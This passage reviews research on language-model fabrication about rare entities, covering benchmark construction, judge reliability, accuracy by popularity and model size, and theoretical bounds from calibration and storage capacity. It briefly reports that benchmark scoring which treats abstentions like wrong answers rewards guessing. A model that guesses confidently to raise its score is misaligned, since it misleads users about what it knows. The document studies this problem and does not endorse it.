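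Some properties have several correct values. The Cinémathèque de Tanger, a cinema in Morocco, has three founders, so a question that asks who founded it should accept any of them. Li's judge has instructions to do this. But if a question asks for a complete list, the builder must score each name and decide how to treat names missing from the catalogue. Wikidata listed nobody who influenced Fischer, so Boudourides's program counted the model's answers, Hegel and Kant, as unmatched, although they could still be correct.

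When an answer is a measurement, scoring how far it is from the recorded value gives more information than marking it right or wrong. Braslavski and colleagues extracted river lengths from the models' texts and calculated how far each was from the length in Wikidata. This distinguishes a small discrepancy, which might reflect different ways of measuring a river, from a wild guess.

Many test builders use a model as the judge because it can recognise aliases and read whole sentences. Li uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and estimates from a manual check that it mislabels 0.1% to 0.2% of responses. That rate is plausible for founding years, where the judge mostly compares two numbers, but less obviously so for researchers, where it must classify details as genuine or not.

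### Auditing and scoring

The last step is to check a sample by hand. For the Tarnholt question, an auditor would look up the museum's history, make sure the question identifies only one museum, and read the model's full answer to see whether the label is right. The sample should include answers from every popularity band, and answers marked correct as well as wrong. Otherwise, the auditor could miss errors concentrated among rare entities, or false answers the judge accepted.

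Li checked the Wikidata questions in the three hardest tiers against other sources and made 119 changes, but Sturb and LawrenceC still flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or incorrect. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, without outside review. The revised paper removes 89 questions and reports results for the remaining 1,311.

Li originally subtracted a point for each wrong answer. The review also found that the paper's text allowed a model's score for a tier to fall below zero, but the code raised negative scores to zero. Raising them greatly affected the estimates of model size. The revised version has no penalty, so a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero.

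The dispute matters less for fabrication rates, because the judge's labels do not depend on how many points each is worth. But the revised score cannot replace those labels. A model that answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and invents the other 60 answers receives the same score as one that answers 40 correctly and abstains on the rest.

### Several facts in one question

Single questions give clear labels, but they cannot show whether a model that gets the Tarnholt Museum's founding year wrong can still identify the museum. KGHaluBench, the benchmark by Robertson and colleagues, is meant to distinguish a wrong detail from unfamiliarity with the entity. It asks for an overview that includes three facts, which for the Tarnholt Museum might be the founding year, the founder and the director. Entities are drawn at random from Wikidata, with more weight given to less common types, and the facts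 are also chosen at random.

A program first compares the response with the entity's Wikipedia description, giving 70% of the weight to similarity in meaning and 30% to shared words. If the two differ too much, the whole response counts as a hallucination about the entity. If they don't, other models check whether the response correctly states each of the three facts. A response that describes the Tarnholt Museum as an art gallery should fail at the first stage, while one that describes it as a maritime museum but wrongly says it was founded in 1934 should pass that stage and fail on the year.

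This distinction helps in comparing models, but the labels are less reliable than those for single facts. The program's labels matched human judgments 79% of the time at the first stage and 88% at the second. A general passage about maritime museums might pass the first stage without showing any knowledge of this particular museum.

Random selection doesn't guarantee a representative sample of rare entities. The program discards an entity if it has fewer than three usable facts or lacks any of the statistics used to estimate popularity, which probably removes many of the most obscure records. Each run has 150 new questions, and Robertson and colleagues average ten runs per model. Using new questions makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but a difference in scores between two runs may come from the questions. The researchers adjust accuracy for estimated difficulty to reduce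 this problem. Their accuracy score also gives one point out of a possible three for abstaining, so it is not simply the share of facts that a model gets right.

### Open-ended descriptions

Braslavski and colleagues let the model choose which facts to state. They ask it to describe a river, disaster or car model, and a second language model splits the response into about 25 to 30 separate claims. The second model then compares each claim with passages from Wikipedia and labels it as supported or not supported. Asking for a description resembles how people often use language models, and it can catch errors about facts that a question writer would not have thought to ask about. But the method is slow, and checking one model's responses to all 3,000 entities took 36 hours on a single graphics card.

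The main drawback for measuring fabrication is that "not supported" covers both false and unverifiable claims. For example, GPT-5 wrote that Tropical Storm Edouard never reached hurricane strength. The checker found no support for this in the storm's own article or in search results from Wikipedia. It found support only after the researchers added pages that link to the article. Articles about rare entities tend to be shorter, so missing evidence could explain some of the apparent increase in errors. The extra pages are meant to reduce this effect, but they cannot supply facts that Wikipedia lacks.

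Comparing river lengths avoids this problem by checking one specific fact in each text, but it depends on the catalogue being right. Wikidata listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long, while Wikipedia listed it as 156 miles. The comparison also covers only some of the rivers. For GPT-5, the researchers could compare 76 of the 81 rivers in the most popular band but only 420 of the 719 in the least popular, presumably because the model's text or Wikidata gave no length for the others. If GPT-5 tended to leave out lengths it did not know, its average error on the least popular rivers would look smaller than if it had been asked for every length directly.

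## How do errors change as entities become rarer?

Language models answer fewer questions correctly as entities become rarer. Researchers have found this in models of very different sizes, using document counts, page views and citations to measure rarity. It is less clear whether models also fabricate more about rare entities, because many of these studies count invented answers and admissions of ignorance as the same failure.

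### Document counts and a retraining experiment

Kandpal and colleagues measured how models' accuracy varied with the number of training documents that name both a question's subject and its answer. They tested two families of models with public training text, BLOOM (560 million to 176 billion weights) and GPT-Neo (125 million to 20 billion). Each prompt contained four sample questions with answers, then a new question. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one.

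The largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when they had around ten matching documents, and more than 55% when they had around ten thousand. The trend also held for GPT-Neo and on a second question set, Natural Questions. On questions with more than 100,000 matching documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest.

This comparison would mislead if questions about obscure subjects were harder. To check, the researchers measured how well human annotators answered Natural Questions when given the relevant Wikipedia text. People did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, possibly because those questions ask for simpler facts and the articles are shorter. The questions about rare subjects were therefore not harder to understand, although they may have differed in other ways, such as how easy the answers were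 to guess.

The researchers also ran an experiment that supports a causal claim. They trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a large collection of web pages. They picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts, deleted every matching document from C4, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many matching documents, but only slightly differently on questions with few, because the first model had already done badly on those.

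The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. A third model, trained without a random 30% of the documents, would have shown how much of the drop came from the shorter training. The experiment also did not test whether making rare facts common improves recall. It is still the strongest evidence here that training on documents about a fact causes a model to recall it, since the studies below compare existing models and questions without changing the training text.

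Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how much larger models would need to be to learn rare facts. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset that had fewer than 100 matching documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of its size. Extending that line, they concluded that competitive accuracy might take a quadrillion weights, more than 5,000 times as many as the largest BLOOM model. Such a long extrapolation could easily be wrong, because it depends on later models being trained much like BLOOM.

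Exact matching counts a false birthplace, an "I don't know" and a correct answer in unexpected words as failures, so none of these results is a fabrication rate.

### Separating wrong answers from missing ones

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) introduced PopQA, a set of questions made from Wikidata triples, and measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. According to Li's summary, models were unreliable on less popular facts, and retrieval succeeded where the models' own knowledge failed. However, comparing popular with unpopular subjects cannot show that more documents would have produced more correct answers.

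Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) counted wrong and missing answers separately in *Head-to-Tail*. They made 18,171 questions from DBpedia, the film database IMDb, the book site Goodreads and two academic catalogues, one of them DBLP. They ranked the entities of each type by popularity and split the ranking into a head, a torso and a tail, each with a third of the total popularity. This put only 767 IMDb titles in the head, for example, and about 7.5 million, or more than 99.9%, in the tail.

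The prompts asked for brief answers and told the models to reply "unsure" when they were not confident. ChatGPT judged the answers, and its labels agreed with human judgments on 98% of a sample of 840. Every question template appeared equally often in all three groups, so a different mix of questions cannot explain the differences between them.

They tested 16 models. The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2-70B. The first three columns are shares of all questions, and the last two use the denominators introduced earlier. "Wrong" includes partly incorrect answers.

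| | Correct | Wrong | Missing | Wrong per answer | Wrong per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 37% | 39% |
| GPT-4, tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 46% | 20% |
| Llama 2-70B, head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 65% | 36% |
| Llama 2-70B, tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% | 86% | 41% |

Both models gave less than half as many correct answers about obscure entities (the tail) as about famous ones (the head). Llama 2-70B also gave more wrong answers about tail entities, but GPT-4 gave fewer, because it responded "unsure" far more often. But when GPT-4 did give an answer, it was wrong more often for tail entities (46%) than for head entities (37%).

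GPT-4's results for films show the difference between accuracy and fabrication even more clearly. Its accuracy fell from 59.3% for the head to 10.9% for the tail, while its share of wrong answers barely changed, from 14.8% to 14.7%. LLaMA-33B, an older Meta model, almost never abstained and gave wrong answers to 80% of all questions.

Some wrong answers suggest confusion with a better-known namesake. When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 who wrote the 1996 book *Choke*, it named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a different novel with that title. The gold answer was Stuart Woods. This counts as a fabrication under the definition used here because the question included the year.

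### Fact frequency during training

Most studies test only finished models. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead tested OLMo-7B at many points during its training on Dolma, up to step 400,000 (about 1.7 trillion tokens). They asked it about 1,197 facts of 12 kinds, such as capitals and religions, in each of 12 languages. They estimated each fact's frequency by counting the Dolma documents that contain both its subject and its answer.

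In English, OLMo-7B reached about 80% accuracy after 50,000 training steps and improved little after that. Across all languages, frequency and recall were weakly related at 5,000 and 10,000 steps but strongly related by 30,000, when the logarithm of frequency had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with the probability that the model recalled a fact. The correlation was 0.93 at 400,000 steps.

Frequency predicts the recall of individual facts less well than these correlations suggest. Each probability of recall is calculated from a group of facts, which averages out the exceptions. Liu and colleagues also tried to predict whether the model would recall each fact, using the best frequency cutoff for each language. For English, the cutoff was 108 documents, and the predictions were right for 82% of the facts. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting that it would recall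 all of them would have been nearly as accurate. Most of the English facts were common, so the test provides little information about rare ones.

The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that testing causes would require changing the training text. They also did not separate wrong answers from abstentions, so their results show when frequent facts become easier to recall than rare ones, but not what the model produces when recall fails.

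### Tiers of difficulty and model size

Li's revised results cover 201 models and 1,311 questions in seven tiers. The table shows accuracy for four models of known size and for GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models tested, whose size OpenAI has not published. Answers to questions about computer scientists can earn half a point, so these figures are average scores rather than exact shares of correct answers.

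| Model | Weights | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 87% | 60% | 13% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 97% | 96% | 51% | 26% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 71 billion | 98% | 99% | 84% | 71% | 30% | 10% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 99% | 99% | 96% | 89% | 64% | 23% | 10% |
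| GPT-5.5 | Undisclosed | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% | 95% | 67% | 20% |

Li sorted the questions by which models could answer them, which partly explains the decline from left to right, so the differences between rows are more informative. Among 93 models of known size, each tenfold increase in the number of weights added about 16 percentage points to overall accuracy. The gain was only 7 points in the first tier, where most models already did well, and about 30 in the fourth. It fell to 8 points in the sixth tier and 2 in the seventh, where even the largest of these models failed most questions. Larger models therefore remain accurate on rarer facts than smaller models do, but their accuracy still drops on the rarest ones.

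A model's release date mattered much less than its size. In an analysis of 100 models, Li estimated that factual accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Newer small models may still reason much better than older ones.

In the seventh tier, the median model scored about 8% and the best scored 22% to 28%. These scores should be interpreted with particular care because Li attributes part of them to lucky or partly informed guesses and identified nine questions that were too easy for the tier.

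### Researchers and publications

Citation counts do not depend on how models answer, so they avoid the circularity of the tiers. Li grouped the 345 computer scientists by their citations in OpenAlex and calculated the average recognition rate across 140 models.

| Citations | Researchers | Average recognition | Recognised by more than half of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 36 | 7% | 0% |
| 100–499 | 78 | 16% | 10% |
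| 500–999 | 47 | 24% | 19% |
| 1,000–4,999 | 111 | 38% | 37% |
| 5,000–9,999 | 41 | 52% | 61% |
| 10,000 or more | 32 | 59% | 69% |

Recognition rises steadily with citation count, with no sharp threshold. None of the researchers with fewer than 50 citations had a recognition rate above 15%, but many with more than 10,000 were still below 25%. Some of these highly cited profiles may include the citations of namesakes, as described earlier.

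Recognition also varied by field. Models recognised researchers in programming languages 44% of the time on average, compared with 18% for computer architecture, even though the architecture researchers averaged more citations. Li suggests that programming languages generate more tutorials, course notes and software documentation, but did not measure the amount of this text.

*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) compares the accuracy of generated references with their citation counts. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, then looked up all 100 references in Google Scholar. Fifteen were completely correct (two points each), 68 described a real paper but had at least one wrong detail (one point), and 17 described papers that do not exist (no points). References cited more than the median of 818 times averaged 1.245 points,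 while those cited less averaged 0.725.

Part of that difference may arise because nonexistent papers have no citations, so the 17 invented references presumably all fell in the low-citation group. If so, leaving them out would raise that group's average to about 1.1, much closer to the other group's.

A better test uses only the real papers and measures how closely each generated reference matched the correct one. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) extended the analysis of the same 100 references. It converted each generated reference and its correct version into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculated their similarity, with 1 indicating a perfect match. Similarity correlated at 0.75 with the logarithm of citations. On the fitted line, similarity rises by about 0.20 with each tenfold increase in citations.

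Niimi identifies two thresholds. The first, at about 90 citations, is the midpoint of an S-shaped curve fitted to the similarity scores after rescaling them from 0 to 1. It marks the steepest part of the curve, so it does not mean that half of the references at that level are correct. (The shorter report rounds this threshold to 100 citations and the other to 1,000.)

The data support a gradual improvement with citations better than they support the second threshold, 1,248 citations, beyond which GPT-4.1 is supposed to reproduce references almost word for word. That figure is the citation count of the least-cited paper in a cluster of nearly perfect references. Several papers with far more citations still had errors. For example, GPT-4.1 gave the wrong year and publication venue for a well-known paper on retrieval-augmented generation, which had 12,218 citations. On the fitted line, similarity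 at 1,248 citations is only about 0.76, and another reference in the study scored 0.80 even though its co-authors, journal, volume and page numbers were invented.

The model also chose which papers to list, so the sample cannot represent rarely cited papers in general. Researchers could instead select papers from OpenAlex within citation bands and ask the model about each one. Niimi's instructions let the model leave uncertain fields blank but required five papers in a fixed format with no explanation. Niimi notes that these requirements effectively prevented the model from saying that it did not know.

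### Popular entities and rare facts

The earlier comparison of names with founding years showed that models can recognise a popular entity's name but not a particular fact about it. In Li's data, the share of names recognised exceeded the share of founding years recognised by 26 percentage points for entities with articles in 16 or more language editions of Wikipedia. The gap was only 4 points for entities with articles in one to five editions, where models recognised 30% of the names and 26% of the years.

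The type of entity makes a large difference too. Li calculated the recognition rate expected from the number of language editions, then compared it with the actual rate for each kind of founding or opening year:

| Founding or opening year of | Questions | Difference from expected recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Journals | 40 | +20 points |
| Universities | 60 | +12 points |
| Museums | 37 | −10 points |
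| Sports clubs | 37 | −14 points |
| Bridges | 20 | −22 points |
| Towns and other places | 44 | −31 points |

A journal and a town with the same number of language editions could therefore differ by about 50 points. The estimates are rough because each group is small, but the differences are too large to ignore. A test would greatly exaggerate the effect of rarity if its popular band contained mostly journals and its rare band mostly towns.

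Recognition also varies with when an entity was founded. Models did best on entities founded between 1900 and 1950, with an average recognition rate of 40%, compared with 25% for those founded before 1800 and 26% for those founded since 2000. Li suggests that older entities have fewer digital records and newer ones have had less time to accumulate coverage.

Models also often give wrong answers about years. Li reports that models gave wrong answers to 37% to 47% of questions about years but to less than 1% of questions about capitals. A model can always produce a plausible year, but the gap may also reflect rarity, since the capital of Norway appears in far more documents than the founding year of a small museum.

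Niimi found similar differences between the parts of a single reference. Among the 68 partly wrong references, titles and first authors became more accurate as citations increased, even at fairly low citation counts. Full author lists and journal names began to improve only at around 1,000 citations, and the accuracy of the publication year was almost unrelated to citation count. Niimi suggests that the model estimates the year from when a topic was active. The prompt is another possible explanation, because it asked for recent papers and used 2023 as the sample year in its template. In all four error cases that the study describes in detail, the model gave 2023 as the year, but none of the real papers appeared then.

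Shared names also widen the gap between popularity and recall. After accounting for citations, Li found that models recognised 23% of computer scientists with common East Asian surnames and 45% of those with uniquely spelled names. A text about one person does little to help a model answer questions about another person with the same name, and may weaken the model's association between that name and facts about the other person. However, if OpenAlex often credits people with common names with their namesakes' citations, their citation counts will be too high and the comparison will exaggerate the effect.

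The rarity of the property has no consistent effect on accuracy. Sun and colleagues divided the properties in their DBpedia questions by popularity. GPT-4 answered 43% of questions about common properties correctly and 37% about rare ones, but ChatGPT did slightly better on rare properties, with 22% against 19%. Rare properties may include some that are easy to guess.

### The language of the question

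An entity's popularity also varies between languages, which makes it hard to tell whether a model fails because of the question's language or the entity's obscurity. *A Wikidata-Based Framework to Measure Cross-Lingual Bias in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Iferroudjene, Poggel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called WILA-PopQA to separate these effects. The test covers 2,079 deceased public figures from Wikidata, such as writers and politicians, divided into nine groups of 231 according to a language the person used. Each group has the same distribution of Wikipedia language editions.

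The researchers asked 12 models with 7 to 16 billion weights for each person's birth date, birthplace, citizenship and occupation, in all nine languages. The language of the question accounted for 63% of the variation in scores for birthplaces and 91% for occupations. Arabic questions had the lowest scores for every property. Scores were highest in English and German for citizenship and in Italian for birthplaces, even for people with no particular connection to Italy.

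Asking about a person in that person's own language did not reliably improve scores. For Arabic-speaking people, questions in English or German sometimes produced much better scores than questions in Arabic. Scores also varied far more across languages for some models than for others. On birthplaces, Qwen3-14B averaged 0.70 out of 1 across the nine languages, with a standard deviation of 0.06, while Moonlight-16B averaged 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.20.

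An answer that named the wrong city in the right country received 0.8 for birthplace, so a high score does not necessarily mean that a model knew where someone was born. For occupations, another model scored how close the answer was in meaning to the catalogue's wording, so some of the variation between languages may come from how well the scoring model handles each language.

Differences between properties were even larger than differences between languages. Average scores for citizenship ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 across the 12 models, but no model scored above 0.10 for birth dates. Iferroudjene and colleagues point out that citizenship is easier partly because a model can often infer it from a name. About 88% of responses to the birth-date questions contained a date in the required format. Only 1.0% of those dates were exactly right, another 1.2% had the right year and month, 7.2% had only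 the right year, and nearly 90% had no such match. Everyone in the test had articles in at least nine Wikipedia language editions, so models can fabricate very often about people who are not especially obscure.

Models can also answer a question in one language with facts learned in another. Liu and colleagues found 330 facts that OLMo-7B recalled correctly in Russian despite falling below the Russian frequency cutoff, compared with only seven such facts in English. They attribute most of these cases to transfer from English, since the model's internal representations of these questions were closer to those of their English versions than was the case for rare facts it got wrong. However, many of the facts had few possible answers, such as continents or religions, so lucky guesses probably contributed. If transfer is common, counting only documents in the question's language will underestimate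 how often the model saw some facts in training.

### Falling accuracy without rising fabrication

Li's results show that two models can lose accuracy at almost the same rate but differ greatly in how often they give false answers. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini. All figures are per question, and the remaining responses are mostly abstentions.

| | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: wrong | GPT-4.1 mini: correct | GPT-4.1 mini: wrong |
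|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 3 | 91% | 3% | 94% | 6% |
| Tier 4 | 80% | 6% | 81% | 19% |
| Tier 5 | 56% | 2% | 54% | 46% |
| Tier 6 | 25% | 15% | 25% | 74% |
| Tier 7 | 9% | 18% | 17% | 83% |

In the sixth tier, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o both had 25% accuracy, but GPT-4.1 mini gave about five times as many wrong answers. It seldom abstained, so as entities became rarer, its wrong answers increased nearly as much as its correct answers decreased. GPT-4o mostly abstained instead. Its wrong answers rose overall from 3% in the third tier to 18% in the seventh, much less than its accuracy fell.

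GPT-4o also gave fewer wrong answers in the fifth tier than in the fourth, although the questions were harder. The mix of questions may explain this. Half of the original fifth-tier questions were about computer scientists, compared with about a quarter in the fourth tier. Those questions explicitly invite the model to say that it does not know the person. In the sixth tier, the share of these questions fell to about 30%, and GPT-4o's rate of wrong answers rose to 15%. Testing this explanation would require separate results for each kind of question within a tier.

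## Why do models get rare facts wrong?

A model can answer a question about a rare entity from its weights only if the training text contained the fact, the weights retained it, and the question prompts the model to retrieve it. Some researchers attribute errors to facts missing from the training text, others to the limited storage in a model's weights, and others to the difficulty of retrieving stored facts.

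### Facts missing from the training text

Suppose a training set consists of 20 documents, each giving the founding year of one museum. Seven cover the Louvre, five the Prado and three the Rijksmuseum. The other five each cover a different obscure museum, including the Tarnholt Museum. In 1953, I. J. Good, building on work by Alan Turing, published a way to estimate the probability that the next document will give a fact that is not yet in the set. This Good–Turing estimate is the share of documents whose fact appears exactly once, which is 5 of 20, or 25%.

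We can see why by removing each document in turn and checking whether the other 19 contain its fact. They do for each of the 15 documents on famous museums, but not for the five on obscure ones. If each of the 20 was equally likely to arrive last, about a quarter of new documents should contain a new fact. The method doesn't require knowing how many museums exist, and it becomes more accurate with more documents.

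*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses this estimate to derive a lower bound on how often pretrained models fabricate facts. The bound applies only to arbitrary facts, such as founding years, which no rule can predict. A model can work out systematic facts, such as 17 being less than 252,395, without having seen them.

The bound also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala group together statements that a language model produces with about the same probability. The model is calibrated if it produces each group about as often as the group occurs in the kind of text it was trained on. In the museum example, a calibrated model would state a founding year for an unseen museum in about 25% of its texts, because new documents would do so too. But nothing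 in the training set indicates when each unseen museum was founded. With about 500 candidate years for each, nearly all of these statements would be false.

In simplified form, the bound holds with at least 99% probability:

Fabrications per generated text ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ false statements) − 7/√n

Miscalibration runs from 0 to 1, and n is the number of training documents. If the share of facts seen once is 25% and miscalibration is 0.05, at least about 20% of generated texts, minus the last two terms, contain a fabrication. The final term is only 0.7 percentage points for a million documents. The term before it is negligible for academic references, because there are vastly more plausible false references than real ones, but it is 60 percentage points for founding years, which have 499 false candidates for every true one. The 2024 bound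 therefore guarantees some fabrication about founding years only if facts seen once make up more than 60% of the total.

The bound uses the number of facts seen once to estimate how many facts the training set lacks. It does not imply that models get the facts they saw once wrong. A model could memorise the years of all five obscure museums and still fabricate years for museums missing from the training set. Kalai and Vempala also show that a much stronger general bound is impossible. They describe a procedure that repeats memorised facts most of the time and otherwise picks unseen statements at random. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its fabrication rate does not exceed the share of facts seen once.

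Kalai and Vempala assume that each document contains at most one fact, that the training text contains no errors, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. The last assumption often fails. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that under this assumption, a model has almost no chance of stating a truth it has not seen. In materials science and genomics, known results make some unseen statements much more plausible than others. When the researchers trained models on data with more facts that appeared only once, the models made more correct discoveries. Catalogue facts also vary in how predictable they are, so the bound suits founding years and birthdays better than citizenship, which can often be guessed from a name.

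### Questions and abstentions

In a 2025 OpenAI paper, Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues extended the argument to questions that a model can decline to answer. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and received three different wrong dates. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to fabricate answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions.

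The newer bound is much more useful for dates because it replaces the deduction of 60 percentage points for founding years with one of about 0.4 points. Its allowance for chance is about 0.5 points with a billion training examples. However, it assumes that questions come up in the same proportions as in the training text. A test that selects obscure museums breaks this assumption, so the fabrication rate it measures could be far higher than the share of facts seen once.

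The paper also explains why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. Pretraining adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable. If a model gave too much probability in total to the statements it rated as likely, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, so further training should remove most of that excess. On a multiple-choice test, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred responses.

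The bound therefore does not make fabrication inevitable in a finished product. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never fabricate, but it would not be calibrated. The OpenAI researchers blame the persistence of fabrication partly on how developers score their models. In nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, an abstention scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 1-in-500 chance of being right scores slightly higher on average than "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold in the instructions and penalising errors to match, for example by deducting nine points for a wrong answer when the threshold is 90%. Their evidence is a survey of benchmarks. Measuring how much fabrication the incentive causes would require an experiment that trains models under different scoring rules.

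### Simulations of the bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often facts repeat. They began with bigram models, simple language models that choose each item based only on the previous one. Each training fact was a list from IMDb giving an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. They trained each model on 10,000 such lists, sampled so that the share of facts seen once ranged from 0% to 100% across models. The share of generated lists that were false rose with it, roughly linearly, from about 0% to about 50%. This is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose.

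The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of single occurrences. Because every training set was the same size, sets with less repetition also contained more distinct films. A bigram model predicts the year from the genre alone, so more films also create more ways for it to combine details wrongly.

Miao and Kearns then changed calibration while keeping the share of facts seen once the same. They gave some training examples extra weight by counting their word pairs twice. In training sets of 5,000 lists, upweighting 312 lists (about 6%) halved the fabrication rate in some cases. The effect was largest where many facts appeared only once. When they upweighted nearly all the examples, the rate returned to its original level, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

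They repeated the test on larger models, which they trained further on 10,000 invented biographies. In T5-Small, a Google model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut fabrication by roughly 40%. In two versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, the same late repetition increased fabrication, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. Repeating examples at both stages did not help any of the models.

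These reductions are in freely generated text, where a model can lower its fabrication rate by producing the upweighted facts more often, without learning anything about other entities. After upweighting, T5-Small's accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas ordinary training continued to improve it slowly. The reductions support the predicted link between calibration and fabrication, but there is little reason to expect upweighting to help a user who asks about the Tarnholt Museum.

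### Limited storage

Facts that appear only once in the training text cannot explain all errors. Kalai and Vempala note that references to papers usually appear several times, because authors list them on CVs and several indexes copy them. Their bound therefore does not explain why models often invent such references. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. Models also seem to miss other facts that appear several times. The largest BLOOM model correctly answered only about a quarter of the TriviaQA questions with around ten matching documents, although roughly three of those documents should state the answer.

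Researchers measure storage in bits. One bit distinguishes two possibilities and nine bits distinguish 512, so a founding year with 500 candidates takes about nine bits. Li cites estimates of about 2 and 3.6 bits stored per weight. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports that capacity in small models, counting the weights that represent the vocabulary, rose from 0.72 to about 2.2 bits per weight as the number of facts grew.

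At two bits per weight, a model with a billion weights could store about 220 million founding years if it stored nothing else. But the same weights must also hold grammar, reasoning skills and every other kind of fact. Li cites an estimate that memorising all of Wikidata would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data. In Li's own test, Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights, answered almost nothing in the three hardest tiers. A few hundred founding years would have fitted easily, so the important question is which facts end up stored in the available space.

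Training favours common facts because storing them improves more predictions. Storing a year that appears in 10,000 documents helps with 10,000 predictions, compared with three for a year that appears in three documents. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) attributes this explanation to analyses that treat a language model as a compressed copy of its training text.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied this competition by training small networks on 32 simple tasks at frequencies they controlled. Their theory predicts that a network with room for a fixed number of features keeps the most useful ones, where a feature's usefulness is its task's frequency multiplied by how much the feature reduces error on that task. For example, a feature that removes 4 units of error in a task making up 1% of the data (0.04) loses its place to one that removes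 1 unit in a task making up 10% (0.10). The networks' errors closely matched the predictions.

In another experiment, the researchers withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps at a time and then reintroduced it. Narrow networks learned a little of the task each time but lost it when training on the common tasks resumed. Wider networks kept what they had learned and built on it, because a wide network soon learns the common tasks well, and further training on them then changes its weights only slightly.

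Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on Dolma, inserting new tasks at chosen frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare, complex tasks. Because the researchers set the frequencies, this is stronger causal evidence than a comparison of finished models. The results may not carry over exactly to rare facts, because learning a task takes many varied examples, while a museum's founding year is a single association.

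### Why accuracy rises with the logarithm of size

The competition for space helps explain why each tenfold increase in model size added a similar number of percentage points to overall accuracy in Li's test. Facts on the web roughly follow Zipf's law, so lowering a frequency threshold tenfold includes about ten times as many facts. If storage grows in proportion to the number of weights, and models store the most common facts first, a model ten times larger can store facts about ten times rarer.

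Suppose a test has five groups of 100 questions, each covering facts ten times rarer than the last. A model that can store only the first two groups scores 40%. If each tenfold increase in size lets a model store one more group, the next two models score 60% and 80%, and the scores lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size. But if all 500 questions came from the rarest group, all three models would score zero. The straight line therefore depends on how the test spreads its questions across levels of rarity as well as on how models store facts. In Li's data, accuracy within a single tier of rarity follows an S-shaped curve, and averaging seven such curves with different midpoints gives nearly a straight line.

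Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, provide some evidence that storage matters more than computation. In Li's data, the total number of weights accounted for 67% of the variation in these models' accuracy, compared with 41% for the number used per token. This fits the storage explanation because weights that are idle for one token can hold facts needed for another.

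Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured the effects of model size and rarity together. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, and used the number of matching works in OpenAlex to estimate how well the training text covered each topic. The counts ranged from about 1.2 million works on climate change to 32 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. A program compared each reference with several databases, and a model judged its relevance. (Smith co-founded the company that makes the checking program. When the other authors compared it with human ratings, it never passed an invented reference as real, though it missed some real ones.)

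The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to quality scores for 16 models of known size. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines accuracy and relevance. Model size alone explained 42% of the variation, and topic coverage added another 18 percentage points. On the fitted curve, a model needs about twice as many weights to keep the same quality on a topic with a tenth as many papers. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. The researchers estimate that a model would need roughly 50 trillion weights to score 0.90 on rural school dropout, about 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has, though this extrapolates far beyond the data.

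Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. Correctly recalled references had a median of 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the version with 405 billion weights. The smallest models often reused templates. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B listed an author named Smith for all 24 topics.

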